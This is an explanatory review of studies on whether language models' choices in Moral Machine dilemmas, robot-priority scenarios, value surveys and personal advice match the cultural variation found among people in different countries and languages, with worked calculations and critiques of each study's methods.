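
Nearly everyone in a society agrees on most questions of etiquette, but people who share a culture often disagree about moral dilemmas, in which every option harms somebody. Societies differ in how often their members choose each option, so researchers can test whether a model's choices vary in the same way. The models tested so far choose differently in different languages, but these differences bear little relation to how people's choices differ between societies.

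### Forty million decisions about a car

The human data come from the Moral Machine, a website that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues describe in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and click on the outcome they prefer. In one dilemma, the car will kill three elderly pedestrians crossing against the signal if it stays on course, or the man, woman and boy riding in it if it swerves. Some 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million of these decisions.

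The dilemmas varied nine attributes. The characters could be humans or pets, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, and of high or low social status. They could be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians could be crossing legally or illegally. The ninth attribute was whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Worldwide, people most strongly favoured sparing humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old.

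Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were. Three clusters emerged:

- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern:** East Asian countries such as Japan and Taiwan, and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, together with France and some territories with French influence.

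The clusters differ mainly in how strongly people hold each preference. People in the Eastern countries favoured the young over the old much less than people in the other clusters did. People in the Southern countries favoured women and the fit more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly.

These respondents came across a viral website and chose to take part, so they were not a random sample, and their number ranged from 101 in one country to 448,125 in another. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may not match any country's population and probably better resembles the people there who are online and interested in technology. They are somewhat reassured that respondents in countries culturally closer to the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, also made choices closer to American ones. The correlation was 0.49, so the responses reflect some real cultural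 variation but also many other factors.

### How to calculate an attribute's effect

Each dilemma varies several attributes at once, so a single choice doesn't show which of them mattered. Awad and colleagues therefore calculated each attribute's average effect over many dilemmas. Suppose people answer 100 dilemmas, each a choice between a young pedestrian and an old one, with exactly one of the two crossing legally.

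| | Young spared | Old spared |
|---|---|---|
| Young person crosses legally (50 dilemmas) | 45 | 5 |
| Old person crosses legally (50 dilemmas) | 30 | 20 |

People spare the young pedestrian in 75 of the 100 dilemmas and the old one in 25, so the average effect of being young is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. They spare the pedestrian who is crossing legally in 65 dilemmas (45 + 20) and the one crossing illegally in 35, so the average effect of obeying the law is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. Neither attribute distorts the estimate for the other, because the young and old pedestrians each cross legally in half of the dilemmas. If the young pedestrian had always been the one crossing legally, the estimated effect of being young would have been 0.80.

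In the real data, the worldwide effect of being young was 0.49, close to the figure in the example. An effect of this size could mean that everybody favours the young about three times in four, or that three quarters of people always do and the rest never do. The average is the same in both cases, which matters when a model gives the same answer every time.

### The same dilemmas in 107 languages

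Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, turned the website's pictures into short texts for language models. (In the original trolley problem, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.) Their dataset, MultiTP, has 460 vignettes in each of 107 languages, translated with Google Translate. Each vignette appears twice, with the options in opposite orders to cancel out any tendency to pick the first one, for a total of 98,440 prompts. Many models decline to choose who should die, so the researchers began the answer for them with the words "it should save".

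They kept six of the nine attributes: species, number, age, gender, fitness and status. For each one they recorded how often a model spared the side named first in a fixed list, such as the young. They compared the six percentages with the human ones using the ordinary formula for distance, where *h* stands for the human share and *m* for the model's:

misalignment = √[(h₁ − m₁)² + (h₂ − m₂)² + … + (h₆ − m₆)²]

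A model that matches people on four attributes but is off by 30 percentage points on gender and 40 on age would score √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Scores range from 0 for a perfect match to √6, or about 2.45, for the worst possible match. The overall scores below weight each language by its number of speakers.

| Model family | Misalignment |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | 3.1 70B: 0.55; 3 70B: 0.56; 3 8B: 0.57; 3.1 8B: 0.75 |
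| GPT | GPT-3: 0.64; GPT-4: 0.81; GPT-4o mini: 1.45 |
| Qwen 2 | 7B: 0.77; 72B: 1.20 |
| Mistral | 7B: 0.80 |
| Llama 2 | 7B: 0.83; 70B: 0.91; 13B: 1.10 |
| Phi | 3.5 Mini: 0.94; 3 Medium: 1.07; 3.5 MoE: 1.08 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 0.96; 9B: 1.08; 27B: 1.17 |

Even the best scores are not very good. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a typical gap of about 25 percentage points on every attribute.

The measure also penalizes models that answer consistently. If 75% of people would spare the young and a model always does, the model agrees with the majority every time but is still off by 25 points. Jin and colleagues attribute the poor score of GPT-4o mini, which always spared humans over animals, to this all-or-nothing pattern. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always sided with the majority would be off by at most 50 points on each of the six attributes. Its misalignment could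 not exceed √(6 × 0.5²), or about 1.22, and GPT-4o mini scored 1.45. Unless refusals distorted its percentages, GPT-4o mini must also have gone against most people on some attributes. A model that chose at random could not have scored worse than 1.22 either.

### Why the bigger languages did no better

The models' choices depended heavily on the language, with a standard deviation of 15 to 25 percentage points across languages. This seems to contradict another finding, because Jin and colleagues found no sign that models did worse in minor languages, for which they generally have much less training text.

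The two findings are compatible because misalignment can vary a lot between languages without tending to be lower in widely spoken ones. Llama 3.1 70B had a misalignment of 0.38 in Chinese and 0.68 in Spanish, which are both among the world's most widely spoken languages. Its misalignment was 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.59 in Catalan, which have far fewer speakers. Across all 107 languages, the correlation between misalignment and number of speakers was between −0.07 and 0.09 for every model.

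However, the number of speakers is a poor measure of the amount of training text. Bengali has many times more speakers than Dutch but far less text online. The result therefore shows that models were no better aligned in widely spoken languages, but leaves open whether more training text improves alignment.

Some of the variation probably comes from the wording. When Jin and colleagues rephrased the opening of the prompt in five ways, in 14 languages, at least four of the five versions got the same answer for only 76% of the samples. Translation also changes the wording, and its quality was uneven. The researchers recruited people online to rate it, but many languages had only one rater, and the Polish rater's scores averaged 2.3 out of 5.

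The groups of languages in which Llama 3.1 70B made similar choices also bear little relation to culture. One group contains Dutch, Tamil, Georgian and Yoruba, a second contains German, Persian and Swahili, and a third contains English, Arabic and Chinese. If the model had absorbed the preferences of each language's speakers, Dutch and German would probably be in the same group.

Matching languages to people is also hard, because the human data are sorted by country. English prompts have to represent the United States, Ghana and Jamaica, and Spanish prompts have to represent both Spain and Mexico, which belong to different clusters in the human data.

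*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) avoided the translation problem by using dilemmas that people had judged separately in each language. It found only scattered matches between the models' judgements and the values of native speakers. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) tried to separate the effect of the prompt's language on moral judgement from the effect of the language in which the model reasons.

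### One model, opposite results

Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, stayed closer to the original experiment. They generated 6,500 dilemmas with the website's own software, used its translations into ten languages, and kept all nine attributes. Five of the 12 models they tried gave too few usable answers, including all three versions of Llama 2, which refused every time. Another three chose roughly at random.

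None of the models reproduced the three human clusters. The models' choices in Spanish, the only language representing the Southern cluster, were not distinct enough to form a separate cluster. Vida and colleagues suspect that much of the Spanish training text came from Spain, which is in the Western cluster.

Gemini 1.0 Pro came closest to the human preferences, with a root mean squared error of 0.30. Three models chose at random and had errors of 0.32 to 0.34, so even the best model was hardly better than random choice. Llama 3 70B was by far the worst, at 0.67. It tended to run over the larger group rather than the smaller one, and humans rather than pets.

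In MultiTP, the same model was among the best, sparing humans over animals 94% of the time and the larger group 83% of the time. A model can hardly have both sets of preferences, so at least one of the studies must have measured something other than the model's preferences.

The wording of the prompts is a likely explanation. Jin and colleagues asked whom the car should save. Vida and colleagues told the model that it was a self-driving car and must "choose" scenario 1 or 2, where each scenario described who would die. A model that took this to mean choosing whom to save would appear to have the opposite of its actual preferences. This fits the results fairly well, because the model's preferences on species, number and status were the reverse of the human ones, and its preferences were on average almost as strong as people's. Vida and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they report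 that GPT-3.5 spared the smaller group in their study and the larger one in earlier work by Takemoto, who had asked which case was better for autonomous driving.

### Newer and larger models

All the models in both studies are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. The best evidence on later models is from Takemoto (2026). *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* tested 75 model configurations, nearly all released in 2024 or 2025. Larger models made choices closer to people's. Their distance from human preferences was roughly proportional to model size to the power of −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer (10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79). Models that reason at length before answering were closer still, especially the small ones.

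Jin and colleagues found the reverse within the Qwen 2 and Gemma 2 families, where the largest model's choices differed most from people's. The studies used different prompts, attributes and languages, so it isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement.

Takemoto compared the models with a single worldwide average, which mostly reflects Western participants. A model could match that average and still make the same choices for every country. As its choices came closer to the average, they might also become less like those of people in a country like Japan, whose preferences are unusually weak.

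In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compared 20 countries by running MultiTP on seven models with freely available weights. Their method for adapting a model to a country reduced misalignment by 10% to 24% on six of the seven, so at least three quarters of it remained.

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published Moral Machine results for the leading models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured how far the wording and order of the options sway the moral verdicts of somewhat earlier models. The estimated biases were close to zero for GPT-5.5 when it reasoned briefly, but some were substantial for Claude Sonnet 5. A study comparing countries would therefore still need to vary the wording and order, as Jin and colleagues did.

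### Whom should a robot help first?

Few people will ever programme a car to choose its victims. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) adapts the dilemmas to choices a robot might well face, such as whom to help first in a nursing home. It keeps three of the attributes and has three scenarios for each, set in care, education and public services. In one, a robot has time for a single ten-minute session before it shuts down for the night, and must choose between calming an autistic child and calming a grandparent with dementia. The one it doesn't help will have a very bad night. In others, the robot chooses between helping three hotel guests in wheelchairs and helping one, or between a chief executive and a homeless patient.

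The models were GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and one that the paper calls DeepSeek R1, although the identifier it lists, deepseek-chat, was then DeepSeek's name for a different model, V3. The researchers gave each model the nine scenarios in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. They used four styles of prompt and collected 100 answers to each version in April 2025, or 57,600 decisions in total.

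The human data were the Moral Machine's country scores, which run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest.

| Preference | USA | Mexico | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many over few | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| High over low status | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Japan scores 0 because it had the weakest preference for sparing larger groups, not because it was indifferent. Its average effect was 0.374, which corresponds to sparing the larger group about 69% of the time.

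These scores aren't percentages, so Ng and Kasneci compared only the order of the countries, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of countries in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for a perfect order to −1 for a completely reversed one. Suppose a model helps the larger group 100% of the time in the American version, 90% in the Mexican, 95% in the Chinese and 80% in the Japanese. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, but the model ranks China above Mexico, although Mexicans have the stronger preference. Tau is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

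Over all 864 pairs, tau was +0.086, which means only about 74 more pairs were in the right order than in the wrong one. Much of this small success came from one style of prompt, which included examples describing the country's tendency on the attribute in question. Tau was 0.319 with that prompt, and the average without it would have been about 0.01.

Tau treats small and large differences alike. If a model helps the larger group 98 times out of 100 in one country and 97 in another, that pair of countries counts as fully right or fully wrong, although the difference is surely due to chance. Some of the disagreement between the rankings is therefore noise, but noise can't explain why Mistral Large reached a tau of 0.315 while the other three models ranged from −0.051 to 0.069.

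### Ways of getting the order wrong

A tau near zero can occur when a model treats all countries alike or when it gets as many pairs wrong as right. Ng and Kasneci therefore classified each set of 100 answers by whether the country stood in the right order relative to the other three, whether the model mostly chose the side that people favour, and whether its answers varied at all. The table merges their last two categories.

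| Type | Order of countries | Model's usual choice | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Right | The side people favour, with some variation | 8.3% |
| Rigid | Right | The side people favour, nearly every time | 16.3% |
| Overshooting | Right | The side people disfavour | 15.5% |
| Erased | No difference | Almost always the side people favour | 28.3% |
| Inverted | Wrong | The side people favour | 19.6% |
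| Contradictory | Wrong or no difference | The side people disfavour | 12.0% |

Erasure was the most common type, and it was worst when the choice was between many and few. If a model helps the larger group 100 times out of 100 in every country, all six pairs of countries are tied and tau is 0, however much human choices differ between the countries. This happened in nearly half of the many-or-few cases, and in 40 of 48 for GPT-4o. It was more frequent in the dilemma about a hotel filling with smoke (69%) than in the one about a dementia ward (23%).

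This is not clearly a failure, because people in all four countries favour the larger group on balance, and the model's choice matches that preference. Ng and Kasneci object that the model ignores how strong the preference is in each country, and that a rigid rule repeated every day would leave the lone resident without help every time. But the 69% figure for Japan reflects disagreement among people, and it doesn't follow that a robot there should abandon the larger group on three days out of ten. A nursing home might reasonably want a fixed rule, or one under which residents take turns, and neither would reproduce the percentage.

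The paper also reports that models were nearly twice as well calibrated for the United States and Mexico as for China and Japan. This comparison counts only the calibrated and rigid types, which made up about 31% of cases for the first two countries and 18% for the other two. It favours countries with strong preferences. Americans and Mexicans have the two highest scores on all three attributes, so a model that always gives the popular answer in English and Spanish gets credit whenever its answers vary in Chinese or Japanese. The advantage for the United States and Mexico disappears when the overshooting cases are included, as the share in the right order is then 39% for the United States, 40% for Mexico, 37% for China and 44% for Japan.

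Differences between models were much larger. In the American scenarios about status, the DeepSeek model helped the higher-status person 3% of the time on average, and Gemini 90% of the time. GPT-4o sided with the homeless patient in the care scenario and with the celebrity in a scenario about rebooking train tickets, mostly regardless of the country.

The study always made the larger, younger or higher-status side option A, so a habit of choosing A would look like a moral preference. Ng and Kasneci tried to rule this out by lowering all the percentages by the same amount, but that necessarily leaves the order of the countries almost unchanged. This adjustment can't detect a habit that is stronger in one language than in another.

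More seriously, nobody asked people the robot questions. The human scores come from dilemmas about car crashes, in which the larger group might also be crossing illegally, or might survive only if the car swerved. Someone who cares a lot about the law will spare the larger group less often in those dilemmas, but might still help it every time when only the group sizes differ. Ng and Kasneci acknowledge that they had to assume countries would rank in the same order for robots as for cars.

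### What a dilemma can show about norms

In Bicchieri's account, a social norm depends on what people expect of one another. Hardly anyone has expectations about which pedestrian a car should hit, because the situation almost never comes up. The Moral Machine website recorded individuals' preferences in forced choices, and people in a country that splits 70 to 30 on a choice don't share a norm about it.

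The dilemmas also remove most of what people normally use to decide. In the Moral Machine, everybody's age, status and fate are known for certain, and no one is the visitor's relative. The robot scenarios are more ordinary, but Ng and Kasneci deliberately made the harm on both sides comparable. In a real clinic or ticket office, staff would first ask who needs help most urgently or who was there first. Such rules are social norms that may well differ between societies, and these tests don't measure them.

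Another limit is that a choice doesn't reveal what a model knows. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), models' own decisions differed from what they predicted people would do. A model that makes the same choice in Japanese and English might still know that Japanese people favour the young less. MultiTP and the study by Vida and colleagues didn't name a country in the prompt, so they measured models' default choices in each language, not whether models recognize each culture's norms. Llama 2's refusals were also a default, arguably the best one for a chatbot, but they count as missing data.

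A closer match with human choices is not always an improvement, because a system that describes a preference accurately should not necessarily act on it. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the human data. Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers must follow the public on this. They also found that people in more unequal countries gave more weight to social status. A robot that had learned this pattern perfectly would put the chief executive ahead of the homeless patient most readily in the countries where the gap between rich and poor is widest. A robot that ignored status and drew lots would get a tau of about zero, the same as a model that knew nothing about any country.

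## Whose norms do models express when no culture is named?

People who ask a chatbot whether to leave a job or a marriage often don't say where they live. Researchers commonly describe the answers models give in these cases as Western. That can mean that the answers resemble those of people in Western countries, that models describe Western norms more accurately than others, or that models apply Western norms when evaluating people elsewhere. Any one of these could be true without the others. Most of the evidence is about resemblance, and most of it compares broad values rather than norms.

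### A map built from ten survey questions

Studies of this question usually use the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places countries by their residents' answers to ten questions from the World Values Survey. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, with their emphasis on religion, family and authority, to secular values.

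*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten subjects: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities (the "post-materialist index") and personal autonomy. Only the questions on homosexuality and abortion are about whether a behaviour is acceptable.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, turned the answers of people and models into points in the same way:

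1. Express each answer as a number of standard deviations above or below the survey average.
2. Multiply the ten results by a set of weights and add them up. Each axis has its own weights, which come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums that capture the most variation between respondents.
3. Rescale the two sums: x = 1.81 × (first sum) + 0.38, and y = 1.61 × (second sum) − 0.01.
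4. Average the points over a country's respondents or, for a model, over ten wordings of the prompt.

The map's two axes capture 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a model can appear right next to a country and still answer several of the questions differently.

### Five GPT models on the map

Tao and colleagues tested five models that OpenAI released between 2020 and May 2024. They told each model to answer as "an average human being", or as something similar such as a typical person or a world citizen, and measured how far its answers were from those of people in 107 countries and territories. They then repeated the questions with country prompting, which meant telling the model that it was born and living in a particular country.

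| Model | Nearest country | Farthest country | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that moved closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | – | – | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24) | Jordan (5.14) | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86) | Jordan (4.19) | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21) | Jordan (4.34) | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
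| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20) | Jordan (4.10) | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Without a country in the prompt, the models expressed values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries and farthest from those of African and Islamic ones. All five leaned towards self-expression values. They differed more in how secular their values were, with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o more secular than the others. GPT-4 was not especially close to any country.

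The prompt names no culture, but it isn't neutral, because it asks the model to speak for an average human being. Someone who gave the average answer to every question would score zero on both sums and land at (0.38, −0.01). The GPT models' average position was about (3.35, 0.50), three units away. This is a large error in describing the average person, whether or not it also reflects the models' own leanings. A user asking for advice doesn't ask the model to speak for the average person, so the result may not apply to ordinary conversations.

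Country prompting helped for 71% to 81% of countries with the three later models. This share is a poor guide to the benefit because it counts small and large improvements equally. GPT-3 improved for 80% of countries, but its average distance fell by only 0.28. GPT-4o improved for fewer countries but had the smallest average distance after prompting. That distance, 1.57, was still about as large as the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay.

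Atari and colleagues made the same point earlier in *Which Humans?* (2023). According to Nguyen and Ahmad's summary in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), Atari and colleagues found that models' answers to psychological measures were outliers among the world's populations and most resembled those of people in "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies. Tao and colleagues consider their own results consistent with this.

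### What models advise people to do

Advice is closer than survey answers to what users ask for. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, in versions for ten countries. In one, a newly married woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career. Two other language models scored each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores.

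To measure how far the advice departed from local values, he matched each dilemma with a question from the World Values Survey, converted the country's average answer to the same scale of 1 to 5, and subtracted it from the advice score. The average gap was +0.76, so the advice was on average more individualist than local values. The gap was largest in Nigeria (+1.85) and negative in Japan (−0.43). He concludes that the models' advice leans towards Western individualism but reflects an outdated picture of Japan as a group-minded society.

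The country averages below come from the paper's own tables. Rounding moves a few gaps by up to 0.02 from the published figures.

| Country | Advice score | Survey score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.70 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
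| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The paper describes India's gap as the second largest, but by these figures Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps. The models gave Nigerians and Japanese people rather similar advice, and about nine tenths of the difference between those two countries' gaps comes from the survey scores. The main results therefore depend heavily on whether those scores are right.

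Several countries score exactly 1.00 or 5.00 on a question. According to the paper, this means the country's average lies at the end of the answer scale, but that could happen only if every respondent had picked the same extreme answer. More likely, the conversion set the lowest country in some set to 1 and the highest to 5. In that case a 5 doesn't mean "strongly individualist", and subtracting it from an advice score makes little sense.

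The paper may also have used the wrong survey questions. It uses question 45 for attitudes to divorce, 71 for deference to authority and 75 for gender roles. In the survey's 2017 to 2022 questionnaire, question 45 is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, and 71 and 75 are about confidence in the government and in universities. The scores fit this explanation, since Americans and Germans come out as slightly less accepting of "divorce" than Indians. If the data did come from those questions, Japan's top score on both marriage dilemmas has nothing to do with marriage, and the Japanese reversal may not be real.

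The advice scores don't depend on the survey. Only the 300 prompts, out of 840, that named no country measure defaults. Their replies averaged above the midpoint of 3 in every language, from 3.15 in Hindi to 4.23 in English. No human checked the scores, and the two judging models' scores correlated only moderately (0.575). Both models were also given each user's supposed country, which could have biased the scores. An accidental check is reassuring on this point, because the unlabelled Nigerian and American prompts were identical, both being in English, and their replies scored 4.17 and 4.23.

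The models therefore probably lean towards individual choice, but the dilemmas encourage it. The married woman says she doesn't want to give up her career. Another user has had a year of severe anxiety, has a doctor's recommendation to see a therapist, and says "I genuinely need help", while the family objects. A sympathetic aunt in Lagos might well side with both users. Even for Americans, the advice was more individualist than the survey scores. Nobody put the same dilemmas to people in the ten countries, so it is impossible to tell how much of the lean is Western and how much is sympathy for the person asking.

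### The moral of the story

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, did collect human answers to the same task. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and machine-translated every summary into 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people wrote down the moral, giving 588 morals in all. The models had to write morals as a native speaker from the relevant country would, so the study measures how well they vary their answers, not what they say by default.

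Wu and Piper found that story morals written by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more alike across languages than those written by people. They measured similarity in meaning using software that turns sentences into lists of numbers. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages.

This result is weaker evidence of cultural flattening than it seems. Two people who spoke the same language wrote morals barely more similar than two who didn't (a difference of 0.011 on a baseline of 0.42), so nearly all the variation between people was individual. A single model answering 14 times lacks that individual variation, so its answers would be more alike across languages than people's even if it reproduced every cultural difference.

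GPT-4o classified the morals by a standard list of ten human values. It found none of these values in 36% of the morals written by people, compared with only 3% of those written by models. The models mentioned security and benevolence more than people did, and neglected rarer themes such as power and pleasure. Benevolence ranks high in most cultures, so this looks more like a preference for lessons that hardly anyone would dispute than a Western bias. Readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, even when the human author shared their language and region.

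### Is "Western" the right word?

Chinese models mostly don't answer like Chinese people, so the default doesn't simply reflect where a model was built. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared American and Chinese models with people from both countries on the World Values Survey and a questionnaire about moral foundations, and all the models answered more like the Americans. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), two versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek closely matched American survey answers but not Chinese ones, even when prompted in Chinese or instructed to answer as a Chinese person.

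There are exceptions. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) inferred models' values from debate statements and found that the values of Alibaba's Qwen fitted China's on every dimension the paper measured. DeepSeek was closer to the American models on some dimensions, including acceptance of unequal power. Nguyen and Ahmad found that the Chinese-built Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-6B were near GPT-4o on the Inglehart–Welzel map, but two smaller Qwen models were far away at the secular end.

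"Western" is also both too broad and too narrow a label. Tao and colleagues list the three countries nearest to each of four of their models, and the United States is on none of the lists. For everyday norms, Eriksson and colleagues found that most models' defaults were closer to the norms the models attributed to Americans than to Americans' actual norms. When models have to choose a country to talk about, the one they choose most is often Japan.

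That last result comes from *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026), which asked eight models 1,320 questions, such as what values shape family life, in each of 24 languages and told the models to pick the place themselves. About two thirds of the answers concerned a country where the prompt's language is official. Among the rest, Japan came up most often overall, followed by the United States. The study measures which cultures models mention, and a model that often describes Japanese tea ceremonies may still give users advice based on American norms. But it shows that the default culture can differ depending on whether a researcher looks at examples or at values.

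### Training text, human feedback and company policy

The oldest explanation is that most training text is in English. Wang, Jiao and colleagues, in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, used it to explain why GPT models answered questions in other languages with holidays, songs and opinions from English-speaking cultures. It could also explain why Chinese-built models give answers similar to Americans', if their developers train them on much of the same text. Tao and colleagues list the training text, their own English prompts and the values of OpenAI's American staff as possible causes, but could not separate them.

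One way to separate them is to compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the finished chatbot. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did this in English for eight pairs of models. The figures below show the average number of answers that mention each country.

| | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 148 | 341 |
| United States | 299 | 343 |
| India | 146 | 92 |
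| Russia | 26 | 3 |
| Different countries mentioned | 116 | 149 |
| Evenness of mentions (1 = perfectly even) | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The finished models named more countries than the base models did but concentrated their answers on fewer of them. The base models already favoured the United States, presumably because of the text they were trained on, and later training roughly doubled how often they mentioned Japan. In the OLMo models, whose developers publish versions from several stages of training, most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The people who write or select those examples may therefore have more influence on which countries a model mentions than the people who rate its replies in later training.

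Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that later training makes models alike wherever they come from, but their figures suggest that the developer also matters. After this training, mentions of China fell in all five American and French models but rose steeply in all three versions of the Chinese model Qwen, in one case from 32 to 310.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found a similar pattern in how models take sides. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked models which country had acted more justifiably. Six of seven base models were close to neutral between China and other countries. After further training, all three Western-built models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese-built ones moved towards it. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, with odds of about 18 to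 1. With only seven developers, the pattern could still partly be chance, and Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have biases their test missed. Favouring a country in a dispute also differs from sharing its norms, so Qwen could side with China and still advise a Chinese user to put her own wishes first.

There is less evidence on the effect of human feedback. Tao and colleagues suggest that it may have made GPT-3.5-turbo more secular than GPT-3, which had no such training. Jeripity Venkata suspects that raters from individualist societies reward advice that affirms personal choice. Both ideas are plausible, but neither study tested them. A good test would train one copy of a model on ratings from, say, Nigerians and another on ratings from Americans, then compare the norms each copy expresses when no culture is named.

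Company policy seems to explain less than one might expect. Jeripity Venkata points out that Anthropic trains Claude on written principles that include individual autonomy. But GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trains without those principles, had nearly the same gap (+0.92 against +0.89 for Claude), so a model can apparently develop the same lean without them. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* notes that China's government requires Chinese models to embed socialist values, yet those models answered the surveys more like Americans. Such rules may mainly affect what models say about politically sensitive subjects.

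### Resembling, knowing and judging

A model whose default answers resemble a country's values may still describe that country poorly when asked to. GPT-4o's default answers were only 0.20 from Finland's on the map, but when Tao and colleagues told it to answer as a Finn, the distance grew to 2.43. The distance also grew for Switzerland and Luxembourg. For Jordan, the country farthest from the model's defaults, naming the country cut the distance from 4.10 to 0.36.

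*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on the diversity of models' output, reports that models do significantly better on factual questions when these are about Western countries. The GSEN comparison left it doubtful whether they also do better on everyday Western norms.

Whether models judge other people by Western norms is the least studied of the three. Some early evidence comes from an experiment on GPT-3 in Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026). Johnson and her collaborators gave the model texts in several languages that expressed particular values, and in some cases its output altered or even reversed those values. These were selected examples from an early model, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often.

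In the advice audit, many users stated where they were from. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the average advice score only from 4.17 to 3.78, still well on the individualist side. The models might have applied Western standards to a Nigerian family, or they might have given weight to the user's own wishes, which plenty of Nigerians would want from an adviser.

The etiquette stories in NormAd give a clearer answer because each has a local rule that determines whether the behavior is acceptable. In tests by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.6 applied nearly every relevant rule it was given, including ones that Westerners don't share. When given only the country, it hardly ever condemned people for following their own customs. Its much more common mistake was telling a guest that he had done nothing wrong when his hosts would have minded.

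## Do prompts, local languages or further training correct the errors?

If a model judges a dinner in Cairo by the wrong norms, the easiest remedy is to tell it that the dinner is in Cairo. The user could also write in Arabic, and developers could put the relevant norms into the prompt or train the model further. These remedies all change the model's answers but don't always make them more accurate.

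Suppose a model rates the importance of God as 4 out of 10 by default, and naming a country raises its answer to 8. This reduces the error from five points to one if the typical person there would say 9, but increases it from one point to three if that person would say 5. A researcher who checked only whether naming the country changed the answer would count both cases as successes.

### Naming the country

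Naming a country in a prompt makes the model draw more on what it learned from text about that country, but gives it no new facts. Tao and colleagues preferred this to switching languages, partly because languages such as Spanish and Arabic are spoken in countries with different values.

The best recent test is by Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic for Jordan and Spanish for Mexico. They took each model's answer to the plain English question as its default, then tried four other prompts in the local language. Each cell in the table gives the shift, then the gain. The shift is how far the answer moved from the default, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain is how much closer the answer came to the real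 distribution of opinion, and it is negative if the answer moved further away.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.137, −0.005 | 0.105, −0.010 | 0.128, +0.012 | 0.128, −0.034 |
| "I am from Jordan" | 0.166, +0.007 | 0.150, +0.018 | 0.168, +0.038 | 0.169, −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from Jordan" | 0.193, +0.031 | 0.192, +0.019 | 0.216, +0.059 | 0.216, +0.020 |
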